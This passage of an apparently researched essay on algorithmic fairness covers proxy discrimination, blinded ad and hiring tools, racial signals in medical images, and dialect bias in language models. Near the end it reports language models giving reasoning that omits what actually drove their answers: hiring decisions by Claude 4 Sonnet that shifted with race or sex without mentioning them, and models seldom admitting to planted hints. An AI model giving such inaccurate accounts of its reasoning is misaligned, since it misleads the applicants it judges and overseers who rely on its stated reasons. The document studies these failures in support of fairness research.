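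Politicians deciding alone averaged only 1.9 out of 5 for input legitimacy. The rating was about 0.3 points lower when an algorithm made suggestions and 0.5 lower when it decided alone. Politicians with and without an algorithm were rated about the same on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, while the algorithm alone was rated lower. Participants weren't told which criteria the algorithm would use, so the experiment tested reactions to algorithms in government, not agreement on their inputs.

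The later experiment is more relevant, because both versions took account of public opinion. In the summer of 2022, 1,205 Germans read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council chose possible areas. In the other, an AI system proposed sites using data that included how far local people accepted wind power. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, on a five-point scale. Ratings of throughput and output legitimacy did not differ significantly, and describing energy as a matter of national security made no difference.

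People may therefore see a difference between taking part and having their opinions collected as data, and a survey of inputs is closer to the latter. But Lünich and colleagues point out that the two versions differed in both the use of AI and the form of participation, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The gap was also small, and even the citizens' council averaged only about 3 for input legitimacy, the middle of the scale. Respondents only read about a council, and its members might feel very differently.

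These results concern only perceived legitimacy, but they suggest that people see having a say in a decision as separate from the process being fair. An organisation that gets public agreement on its inputs might persuade people that they had more influence without persuading them that the outcomes are better.

### If agreement is only partial evidence

If agreement on the inputs counts for something but can't make a decision legitimate alone, disapproval would usually be more informative than approval. When most people reject an input, the decision-maker owes them a reason for using it, and a defendant who loses because of it hasn't been given a reason that most people would accept. Approval of the inputs leaves open whether the weights and cut points are right, whether the burden on minorities is fair, and whether the decision-maker has the authority to decide. Surveys would then be better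 for identifying inputs that need a special defence than for showing that a finished model is legitimate.

Researchers would also need to report approval separately for the people an input is likely to hurt. A lender that found 90% approval overall and none among frequent movers would have to examine the movers' reasons before using the input. The lender might still use it, as courts do with criminal records, but couldn't justify that decision by citing the 90%.

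People would need a say in more than the list of inputs. The food charity's method lets them influence the weights too, but Lee and colleagues note that algorithms with hundreds of inputs would need new techniques. For those, it may be more realistic to ask people which outcome to predict and which errors to tolerate, and leave the exact weights to specialists who have to explain them publicly.

Agreement would also go out of date. Lazar argues that people must be able to withdraw authorisation, as they can withdraw consent, and they can do so only if they know what is happening. A court that retrained its model or changed a cutoff score would have to tell the public, even if the inputs stayed the same. Approval given in 2016 would do little to justify a model that a company has changed several times since.

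## Can a model use an input that was excluded?

Removing an input from a model may not remove all of its information, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. People who agreed to keep race out of a bail score could therefore get a score that still partly depends on race, even though they approved every input it uses.

### How a deleted input comes back

Suppose a court scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. If released, 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B would reoffend. One neighbourhood is home to 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B. Living there does not affect whether someone reoffends, so members of Group B who live there are no more likely to reoffend than those who live elsewhere.

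| | In the neighbourhood | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 people, 320 would reoffend | 200 people, 80 would reoffend |
| Group B | 200 people, 40 would reoffend | 800 people, 160 would reoffend |
| Everyone | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

A model that has both group and neighbourhood as inputs gives the neighbourhood no weight, because it adds no information once the group is known. If the designers remove the group from the inputs, the neighbourhood becomes the best remaining predictor. The model then predicts a 36% risk for everyone who lives there and 24% for everyone else.

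The average prediction for Group A is 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 24% = 33.6%. For Group B it is 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 24% = 26.4%. The gap is 7.2 points, compared with 20 points if the model had used the group and zero if it had used neither input. So using the neighbourhood restores about a third of the gap.

More segregation brings back more of the gap. If 95% of Group A and 5% of Group B lived in the neighbourhood, 81% of the gap would return. Several weak proxies can also bring back more of the gap than one. Suppose the model gets a second input with the same 80/20 split, such as a preferred shop, and that within each group, shop preference is unrelated to where people live. The two inputs together would bring back 53% of the gap.

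The model also makes different mistakes. The 200 members of Group B who live in the neighbourhood get a score of 36%, although their real risk is 20%. The 200 members of Group A who live elsewhere get 24%, although their real risk is 40%. If the court detains everyone above 30%, it will detain the first 200 and release the second. It would do the opposite if the model used the group. Deleting the group means the court judges people partly by their neighbours' group instead of their own.

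Nobody has to intend any of this. The software only looks for the weights that best fit past outcomes.

### What does "uses race" mean?

Someone who says that a model uses race may mean that its designers supplied race as an input, that race can be inferred from its inputs, or that this information changes its predictions. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Tschantz similarly distinguishes a proxy's capacity to reveal an attribute, a model's use of the proxy, and the effect on outcomes. Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination has no single clear definition.

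Someone can easily check whether race was supplied by reading the list of inputs. Most promises of blinding are about whether an input was supplied. The court's model in the example would pass this check.

To check whether race can be inferred from the inputs, researchers train a second model to predict it. In the example, guessing Group A for everyone in the neighbourhood and Group B for everyone else is right 80% of the time. The result depends on the population. Tschantz imagines an input that is unrelated to race across Georgia but strongly related to it in Atlanta. The result also depends on the type of model, since one that only adds weighted inputs can miss a pattern that appears when two of them are multiplied.

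An attribute may be recoverable and still play no part in the prediction. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant reveals something about a patient's race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia isn't using race in any troubling sense. Tschantz points out that almost any interesting input has some correlation with race, so an auditor who treated every correlation as use of race could object to nearly all of them.

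Testing whether predictions change because of the information is harder. One approach is to remove a suspected proxy, retrain the model and see whether the gap between groups shrinks. In the example it disappears. But the gap would also shrink if neighbourhood did affect reoffending, so the test can't distinguish a proxy from a legitimate input that happens to differ between groups. The test can also miss a proxy if another input carries nearly the same information about race, because the model can use that input instead.

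Blanking out an input in a finished model shows how much that model relies on it, while retraining without the input shows what model the software would have built.

Adding race back to a model can be more informative than taking the proxy out. In the example, living in the neighbourhood raises a prediction by 12 points when race is excluded and has no effect when race is included, so the neighbourhood was only standing in for race, which Tschantz calls substituting. The test requires data on everyone's race, which many organisations don't collect.

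Another approach is to change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the prediction changes. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) combines this with a test for recoverability. It searches a model for any part, including a combination of inputs, that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and strongly affects the output. The user can exempt an input as a "business necessity", so someone still has to judge which proxies are acceptable.

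Changing one input while holding the others fixed can hide an indirect effect. If a person's address affects which jobs they can get, changing the address but not the job history will understate how much the address matters. Letting the other inputs change too captures that effect, but opposite effects can then cancel out and make the model appear to ignore the address.

A counterfactual test compares a model's prediction for a person with the one it would have made if that person had been of another race. Nobody can run this test directly, because race may have influenced where the person grew up, studied and worked. Researchers usually change a signal of race instead, such as the name on a résumé, which measures only that signal's effect. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) proves that deleting a proxy is enough to prevent discrimination based on that proxy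 if it has no causal effect on the remaining inputs. A name might meet this condition, unless past employers turned the person down because of it. But the proof covers only the deleted proxy, and other clues to race can remain in the inputs.

### Facebook's blinded audience tool

The best real-world test of blinding came from a lawsuit against Facebook. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took an advertiser's list of people and found similar users. In 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over housing discrimination, and in the 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, credit and job adverts. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and zip code. Facebook kept the old version for other adverts, so researchers could compare the two.

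Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two tools in late 2019 (*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, 2019). They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York's public voter records, varying the share of men from none to all. They gave each list to both tools, showed the same advert for Google's search page to the resulting audiences, and checked who saw it. When the list was all women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% women and the blinded tool's was 91.2%. When the list was all men, the blinded tool's audience was over 95% men. The blinded tool also reproduced age skews almost fully.

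Facebook doesn't report the race of people who see an advert, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race. To estimate how much of a large reference list of black or white voters each audience contained, they excluded the list and checked how far Facebook's estimate of the audience's size fell.

| Source list | Tool | Share of black voters in the audience | Share of white voters in the audience |
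|---|---|---|---|
| All black | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| All black | Blinded | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| All white | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| All white | Blinded | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Blinding didn't reduce the racial skew, and it slightly increased the skew for the black source list. These results cover only the voters whose race the researchers knew, a small part of audiences of about 2.3 million people, so they are only suggestive about the whole audience.

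Giving a tool a list made up entirely of women is almost the same as asking it to find women, so this is a hard test for blinding. In a test closer to ordinary use, the researchers acted as an employer who wants applicants like its current staff. They gave the blinded tool a list of Facebook employees' email addresses and ran a generic job advert. The audience was 88% men, compared with 54% when the list was of random Americans. Facebook's workforce was 63% men, so the tool seems to have exaggerated the imbalance, although this was a single test with one employer.

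The researchers don't think Facebook built the tool badly or broke the settlement. The Social Science Research Council's summary of *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* reports that both tools also produced racially skewed lists in that study.

Blinding one part of a system to an input does not blind the other parts. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran different job adverts to a blinded audience built from random users. Men made up 28% of the people who saw the advert for supermarket jobs and 66% of those who saw the one for jobs in artificial intelligence, because Facebook's software also decides who in an audience sees which advert. In 2024, The Intercept reported that researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California had found racial discrimination in how Facebook delivered adverts for colleges.

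### Race in X-rays

It was possible to list the inputs that designers had removed from Facebook's tool, but an X-ray has no race field to remove, and radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to do so. The models' AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

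The researchers couldn't find out how the models detected race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. One ninth of a chest X-ray was usually nearly as good as the whole image, and even an image shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels gave better predictions than chance. Designers therefore can't simply crop out the part that reveals race.

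But this may not be true of every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos but could not predict race as accurately. Its experiments suggest that, to the extent the models could predict race, they relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in hospital data.

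These models were trained to predict race, so they show only that it can be recovered. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) froze all but the last step of models trained to detect disease, then retrained that step to predict race, sex or age. The retrained models predicted these well, so the disease models had already encoded the information. Models that encoded more of it tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation for race was 0.71.

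Yang and colleagues caution that a model can encode demographic information without using it. We would expect the correlation if the models did use it, but some other feature of their training could have produced both results.

### Dialect

It is easier to test whether a model uses an excluded input when the data is text, because researchers can change how a person writes without changing what they say. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. They also compared unpaired tweets in the two dialects. They asked 12 language models, including GPT-4, to judge the people who wrote the tweets.

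In one test, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant when the only evidence was something the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

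The prompts did not state anyone's race. When asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved these direct answers but made no clear difference to the judgments based on dialect. A model's direct answers about a group are therefore a poor guide to how it judges members of that group.

The problem persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models, and all of them rated texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, though the difference was statistically significant for only 14. Ranking applicants against each other may increase the bias, since *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger biases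 when models compare texts directly.

It's less clear that the models are reacting to race. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general dislike of dialects or misspellings couldn't explain their results. But in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models attached more negative housing-related words to both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, while for Nigerian Standard English the pattern sometimes reversed. Its speakers share a nationality and race with speakers of Pidgin, so a dialect's prestige seems to matter separately from race. A test designed to detect only race could therefore miss applicants who lose a flat because of their grammar.

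### Language models reading résumés

Employers who blind applications usually remove names first. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of job applicants who were identical except for a typically white or black name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points. The results for sex were similar, with most later models favouring women. So a clue to race or sex can help a group with one version of a model and hurt it with another.

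Removing the name from a résumé leaves many other clues to the applicant's ethnicity and sex. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for real job adverts in Singapore, then added languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Across 18 language models, scores for identifying ethnicity ranged from 0.925 to 0.997, and for identifying sex from 0.911 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. Human volunteers did about as well when they saw all the clues.

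Tan and colleagues then had the models compare each of these résumés with a version that lacked the extra details. On average, the most favoured group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least favoured group's. Chinese men most often came first, and Malay and Indian candidates tended to come last. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably narrow the gap, which on average grew slightly, to 7.2 points.

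The score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130 when the researchers removed languages, so they concluded that languages reveal ethnicity. But they had already removed all the other details, so the test couldn't show what those details would reveal on their own. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 620 invented Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were obvious, and their success ranged from 8.6% to 69% when the clues were subtlest.

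Although the models could infer ethnicity from the clues, there was little sign that they used it to score candidates. When they rated each résumé out of 100 for a job, the overall difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points.

Chen and Xiao also found that the design of a test can create a bias. When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and minority candidates were chosen 39% as often as Anglo ones. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared.

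This flaw doesn't explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties. The two studies used different models and groups, and the Singapore résumés contained stronger clues, including languages. A score difference of a fraction of a point is harmless if the employer interviews everyone who scores above 70, but it could decide who gets the job if the employer hires only the top scorer.

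*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that a model can pass a simple bias test and fail a more realistic one. An instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in short, artificial hiring tasks. But when the researchers added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared, favouring black and female candidates.

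Researchers also removed applicants' names and added only membership of a college's alumni network. Some applicants had attended Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, and others Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured the applicants from the historically black colleges.

In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision about a résumé changed when researchers changed only the signals of race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex in those cases, so reading it would not have revealed that they affected the decisions.

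### What can people agree to when the input is a whole file?

In most of the surveys described so far, people judged inputs that each stand for one fact or a few related facts, such as prior offences or income. A résumé, a medical scan or a letter to a benefits office contains thousands of possible inputs, and nobody can list them in advance. If a survey asked whether it is fair for an employer to use an applicant's résumé, nearly everyone would probably say yes, and the résumé would get a high process fairness score. That score would not tell the employer whether people think it fair to mark someone down for their grammar or for volunteering at a temple.

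*What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) identifies a similar problem in privacy research. One leading theory is about whether information such as a person's age flows as people expect, so it leaves out facts that software infers from other data. The researchers asked 400 students about algorithms that infer personal traits to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. Students expected stereotyping, discrimination or manipulation when an algorithm inferred their demographics or personality, but they were much less inclined to call that information private. Their concern was how someone might use the inference, which a list of documents doesn't cover.

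An employer could make the list of approved inputs meaningful again by first reducing each résumé to a few agreed facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and scoring only those. Applicants could also check these facts for mistakes. But if a language model extracts them by reading the whole file, and one of the approved inputs is a mark for communication skills, that mark can still reflect an applicant's dialect.

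The other option is to agree on how the model must behave. For example, an employer could promise that changing the clues to an applicant's ethnicity will not move their score by more than a point, and let an outsider test this. But the test would cover only the clues the tester thought to change, and the Australian study shows that the results also depend on the type of question. Testing a model that reads scans would be harder still, since nobody knows what to change in an X-ray to alter the patient's apparent race.

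Either way, people would be agreeing to something more complicated than a list of inputs, and they would need specialists to check it. Whether people notice hidden proxies without specialists is a separate question.

### What it costs to remove proxies

One remedy is to delete the proxies as well, but this can make the model less accurate. In the court example, the AUC is 0.62 with the group and 0.57 with only the neighbourhood. With neither, the model gives everyone 30%, and its AUC is 0.50. Deleting real proxies would usually also remove information unrelated to race. For example, a person's address may reveal how far they live from the court, which could affect whether they turn up.

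Tschantz mentions a more selective method, in which the software uses race to fit the weights but the finished model doesn't use it to score anyone. In the example, the software would give the neighbourhood no weight because it has no effect. If distance from the court did matter, the model would keep that part of the neighbourhood's effect. But the designers would need to know everyone's race to build the model.

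Removing a proxy can also make predictions less accurate for each group. A score of 30% for everyone is 10 points too low for Group A and 10 points too high for Group B, whereas the neighbourhood model's averages were off by 6.4 points. Removing proxies along with the excluded input can therefore leave a low-risk group worse off, much as using a sex-blind bail tool would lead to women being jailed unnecessarily.

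Yang and colleagues found something similar when they used several methods to train the medical models to rely less on demographic information. For detecting an enlarged heart, the ordinary models' rate of missed diagnoses differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Some of the methods closed this gap with almost no loss in AUC. But for identifying healthy scans, fairer models gave probabilities whose reliability varied more across groups, and they did worse on other measures of accuracy.

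The improvements in fairness often didn't carry over to other hospitals either. In five of 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, models that were fairer at the original hospital were less fair elsewhere, and in another three they were only weakly fairer. The models that carried the least demographic information were often the fairest at other hospitals.

That last result suggests that removing proxies doesn't always make predictions worse. In the court example, the neighbourhood reflects a real difference in risk. A medical model may instead have learned a coincidence in one hospital's records, and removing it could improve predictions at another hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness, and *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports that adding artificial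 X-rays improved both fairness and diagnosis.

Karvonen and Marks changed their language models' internal activity instead of the inputs. They recorded a model's activity as it read texts about black and white people, averaged it for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the model's representation of race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint between the groups.

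This cut the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5% in every test. It also reduced the bias from college names, even though the researchers had used different texts to find the representation of race. That is fairly direct evidence that the models had been using the college as a sign of race, although a college also signals other things, such as prestige. On a general knowledge test, three of the four models lost about one percentage point or less, and the fourth lost 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which an employer who rents a model from another company normally doesn't have.

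Other remedies treat people differently by race to remove its influence. For example, a designer could record whether each person lives in a neighbourhood, then subtract the share of their group that lives there. If 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B live there, a resident from Group A would get an input of 0.2 (1 − 0.8) and a resident from Group B would get 0.8 (1 − 0.2). Two people in the same building would get different inputs because of their group, which blinding was supposed to prevent.

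Deleting the same information from every file can also affect people unequally. If an employer removes anything that hints at ethnicity, an applicant who ran a temple's food programme loses a year of management experience, while one who ran a secular food programme keeps it. The employer could cut the volunteering section from every résumé, but that would hurt people whose best experience was unpaid.

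## Do people notice hidden proxies, and can approval be won by misdescribing the inputs?

Someone refused a loan can't test the bank's model for proxies the way researchers do. They usually have only the bank's own account of it, such as a list of inputs or a letter explaining the decision. In the main experiment on this question, explanations didn't help people see that an ordinary-looking input was standing in for a sensitive attribute, though many objected once they were told. An organisation can therefore win approval, perhaps without meaning to, for a model that people would reject if they understood it.

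### A women's college as a proxy for sex

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 Americans to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model. The researchers deliberately biased the model against women by giving each borrower in real loan records an invented sex, so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women repaid on time. Some participants saw each borrower's sex. The others instead saw the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The second group's model did not have sex as an input, but it learned to count a women's college against a borrower.

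Each participant judged two rounds of ten borrowers. In each round, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. A bar chart also showed 206 of the participants how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.

Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the model's approval rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men, below the 80% that American guidelines use as a warning sign of discrimination. They told some of the people who saw universities which ones were women's colleges. The rest got only a general example of a proxy, zip code for race. The table shows how each step changed people's rating of the model's fairness (from 1 to 5) and the ratio of women to men they expected to repay (1 means equal rates). "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

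| What people learned | Fairness rating | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|---|
| Sex visible: the chart | -0.89 | -0.13 |
| Sex visible, with chart: the model is biased | -0.01 (n.s.) | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| University visible: the chart | +0.11 (n.s.) | -0.10 |
| University visible, no chart: the model is biased, and which colleges are women's | -0.42 | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| University visible, with chart: the model is biased | -0.43 | +0.10 |
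| University visible, with chart: the model is biased, and which colleges are women's | -0.66 | +0.16 |

The chart revealed the bias when it included sex, but not when the model used college as a proxy for sex. Some participants found an innocent reason why the model counted women's colleges against borrowers. One wrote that a borrower "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether that mattered. People who generally trusted AI were especially likely to think the model that used colleges was fair. Women were no better than men at noticing the bias.

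In both cases, the chart made people's own decisions less fair, even when it helped them see that the model was unfair. Perhaps it gave them reasons to agree with predictions they would otherwise have questioned. Xinru Wang, Chen Liang and Ming Yin found something similar in a 2023 experiment on rental housing, where people kept making less fair decisions after the AI and its explanations were removed.

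Telling people which colleges were women's changed their ratings the most, and people who had the chart then treated women more equally. But this mainly undid the harm the chart had caused. People who had the chart and the full warning rated the model 0.46 points less fair than people who had neither, but their ratio was only 0.03 higher, which was not significant. Some participants forgot which colleges were women's. Others trusted the model anyway, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

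The warning also explained the 80% guideline, which made the researchers' interest obvious, so some people may have lowered their ratings because they thought they should. A women's college is an easy proxy to understand once somebody points it out, but people would probably find it harder to notice, or to accept, that a combination of postcode, shop and phone model does the same thing.

### Approval follows the inputs on display

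Goyal's participants judged models with different inputs. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, kept the recommendations the same and changed only the inputs people saw. They asked 600 people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid a small bonus for each correct answer.

Two groups each got advice from a different model, with the most influential words highlighted. One model used words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that predict a person's sex, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". The researchers chose 14 biographies on which the two models agreed. Six of the recommendations were wrong, all in line with stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers as professors. A third group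 got the same recommendations without any highlighting.

Two groups received the same stereotyped advice from an AI. People who saw job words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for people who saw gendered words highlighted. The highlighting didn't help people spot the mistakes. They were right 57% of the time with job words, 58% with gendered words and 59% with no highlighting, and the differences were not significant.

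People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating rejected 52% of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest rejected 31%. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the study, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation when the highlighting pointed to gender, and that these rejections were no more accurate.

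The highlighting did change who suffered from the errors. With no highlighting, people wrongly classed 41% of the female professors as teachers but only 22% of the male ones. Gendered highlighting cut this gap from 19 points to 10, because people became more willing to call any woman a professor and any man a teacher. Highlighting job words made the AI look fairer but widened the gap.

This is the clearest evidence that people can approve of a model because of the inputs they see, whatever its results. Both models were simple enough for the highlighting to describe them accurately, so nobody had lied to the participants. But the words that indicated a person's sex included obvious ones like "she", so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have objected to a model that relied on "dance" and "engineering" alone. Goyal's results suggest that many people wouldn't have objected to such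 a model.

### Does the style of explanation matter?

An organisation can also explain the same decision in different ways. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four:

- **Influence:** how much each input counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity:** what would have had to be different for the person to get another result.
- **Similar case:** what happened to a past customer like them.
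- **Demographic:** how people of the same age, sex or occupation usually fare.

The researchers interviewed 19 people in a British city, then ran two online experiments with invented decisions that all went against the person concerned. In one, 325 people each read about 12 decisions, with one style of explanation throughout or none. The style generally made no significant difference to how fair people thought the process was. In the other, 65 people read about the same loan or insurance decision explained in all four styles. Here the style did matter, and explanations that cited a similar case did worst. People disliked the idea that someone could pay more because a customer who resembled them had crashed.

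The researchers suggest that people may already have strong opinions about the inputs, which were the same whatever the explanation style. That would fit the bail and insurance surveys. People may also care more about whether they won or lost. Rasel and colleagues describe a study in which explanations improved understanding, but a favourable outcome did more than the style of explanation to make a decision seem fair.

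Since most applicants see only one explanation, a company probably can't gain much by changing only its format, but it can gain more by changing what the explanation reveals. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explaining Models*, using the Broward County bail data. In September 2018, they asked 160 Mechanical Turk workers to judge predictions by one of two models. One model used race in the ordinary way. For the other, the researchers had adjusted the training data so that race had almost no effect. Each worker judged predictions for six defendants, including two whose race could change the prediction under the unadjusted model.

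Workers who already thought race was an unfair input gave lower fairness ratings when an explanation stated directly that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. The other third, who thought race was fair to use or had no view, rated the unadjusted model about as fair as the adjusted one. The result needs repeating, because there were only about 20 workers for each combination of model and explanation style, and the pattern was significant only after the researchers allowed for workers' views on race. It is plausible, though, since whether people object to race changing a prediction depends on their values.

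### How approval can outrun the facts

These experiments suggest several ways in which a survey, or the lack of complaints, could make a model look more acceptable than it is.

Goyal's experiment shows that people may miss a proxy even under its ordinary name. A vaguer name, such as "education history" for a women's college, would presumably make the proxy harder to notice, but Goyal and colleagues didn't test that. The question about finding a job above minimum wage, which hints at social class, could similarly be listed as "employment outlook".

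Lenders might also win approval by bundling inputs. Even if 90% of people accept each of a model's ten inputs, only about 35% might accept all ten, as calculated earlier. If a lender combines the ten into a "reliability score" and asks people about that instead, it might get 90% approval for the same model. This is plausible, but it is based on arithmetic, not an experiment. Kiviat's respondents mostly accepted credit scores for lending and disliked the use of grocery purchases, but Kiviat did not ask them about a credit score that included grocery purchases.

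A complete list of inputs can also omit what the model infers from them. Goyal's participants saw a list that did not include sex, and the explanation did not lower their rating of a model that discriminated by sex. Most of the people who judged bail models for Harrison and colleagues also seem to have assumed that race did not influence a model that lacked it as an input.

An explanation may not match the model. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations containing no information about a system could win about as much trust as real ones. Researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute, which some call "fairwashing". Nobody in Schoeffer's experiment saw a false explanation, but if accurately highlighting harmless words raises approval by a full point out of five, falsely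 highlighting the same words would probably raise it too, because readers couldn't tell the difference.

Finally, an organisation can choose whom to ask and how to word the question, and earlier sections gave good evidence that both choices matter. Support among Germans for using speed to set insurance prices was twice as high when safe drivers got a discount as when unsafe ones paid extra, and the people who picked a hiring algorithm cared more about accuracy than the workers it rejected did. Presentation also matters beyond algorithms that score people. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) reports that people's judgments of how fairly someone had divided a set of goods depended on how the experiment presented the division. These studies show that an organisation could raise its approval figure by choosing its question. They don't show how often organisations do so, and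 an organisation that has never compared two wordings may do it by accident.

### Do language models report what moved their answers?

Simple models have a known formula, so researchers can check an explanation against it. A large language model that sorts job applications can write a fluent reason for each rejection, but nobody can tell whether that reason is true by inspecting the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it persuades people) from its faithfulness (whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer). Researchers can measure faithfulness only indirectly, and their methods don't always agree.

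The most common test is to plant a hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so figures for current models may differ.

Similar problems occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models sometimes answered yes both to whether X was greater than Y and to whether Y was greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer. It also gives cases where a model's reasoning contained nothing false but left out an important part of what determined the choice, so nobody could have predicted the choice from the reasoning.

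A model may also write out reasoning and then not use it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) put mistakes into models' reasoning and checked whether their answers changed. In English, models tended to ignore the mistake when they could recall the answer. In languages with much less training text, such as Yoruba, they were more likely to follow the faulty reasoning to a different answer. This difference matters most for questions that test knowledge. A model has less to recall when it judges a job applicant, so it's unclear which pattern would apply to hiring.

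*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) describes the test closest to a rejection letter, although its "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions. Small open models chose between short profiles, then named one they had ruled out and what it lacked. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific reasons were plainly wrong, because the profile contained the fact that the model had called missing.

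Rastogi then took cases where the fact was missing, added a sentence supplying it, and asked again. In one run of 387 questions, this moved the model's choice to the rejected profile more often than an irrelevant sentence did, so the stated reason seems to have had some effect. Two other runs, one with different models and one with more options, found no significant difference. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the profile the model had named than on one it hadn't mentioned, and that difference has nothing to do with the stated reason.

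None of this shows how often an employer's model would give an applicant a false reason. The evidence from hiring is narrower but more worrying. Karvonen and Marks showed that some of Claude 4 Sonnet's résumé decisions depended on race or sex, yet its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned either (see the previous section). An applicant who read that reasoning would have seen only relevant inputs and, judging by Schoeffer's results, might well have thought the process fair.

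### Testing, disclosing and asking again

Outside testing is the strongest response to most of these problems, because a tester can examine the model's behaviour instead of relying on the organisation's description. If changing the clues to an applicant's sex changes the score, it doesn't matter what the company calls the input, how many other inputs it is combined with, or what explanation the model generates. A tester could also apply Rastogi's method to real rejections by adding whatever the applicant supposedly lacked and checking whether the decision changes. However, testers need access to the model and can still miss some clues, and testing can't show whether researchers surveyed the right people.

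Organisations may have little reason to pay for a real test of their algorithms. In the surveys described earlier, outside audits did little to make companies' decisions seem legitimate, and job seekers valued a bias audit less than any other safeguard. If a reassuring description wins more approval than a real test, companies seeking approval will probably choose the description unless a law or a large customer requires the test.

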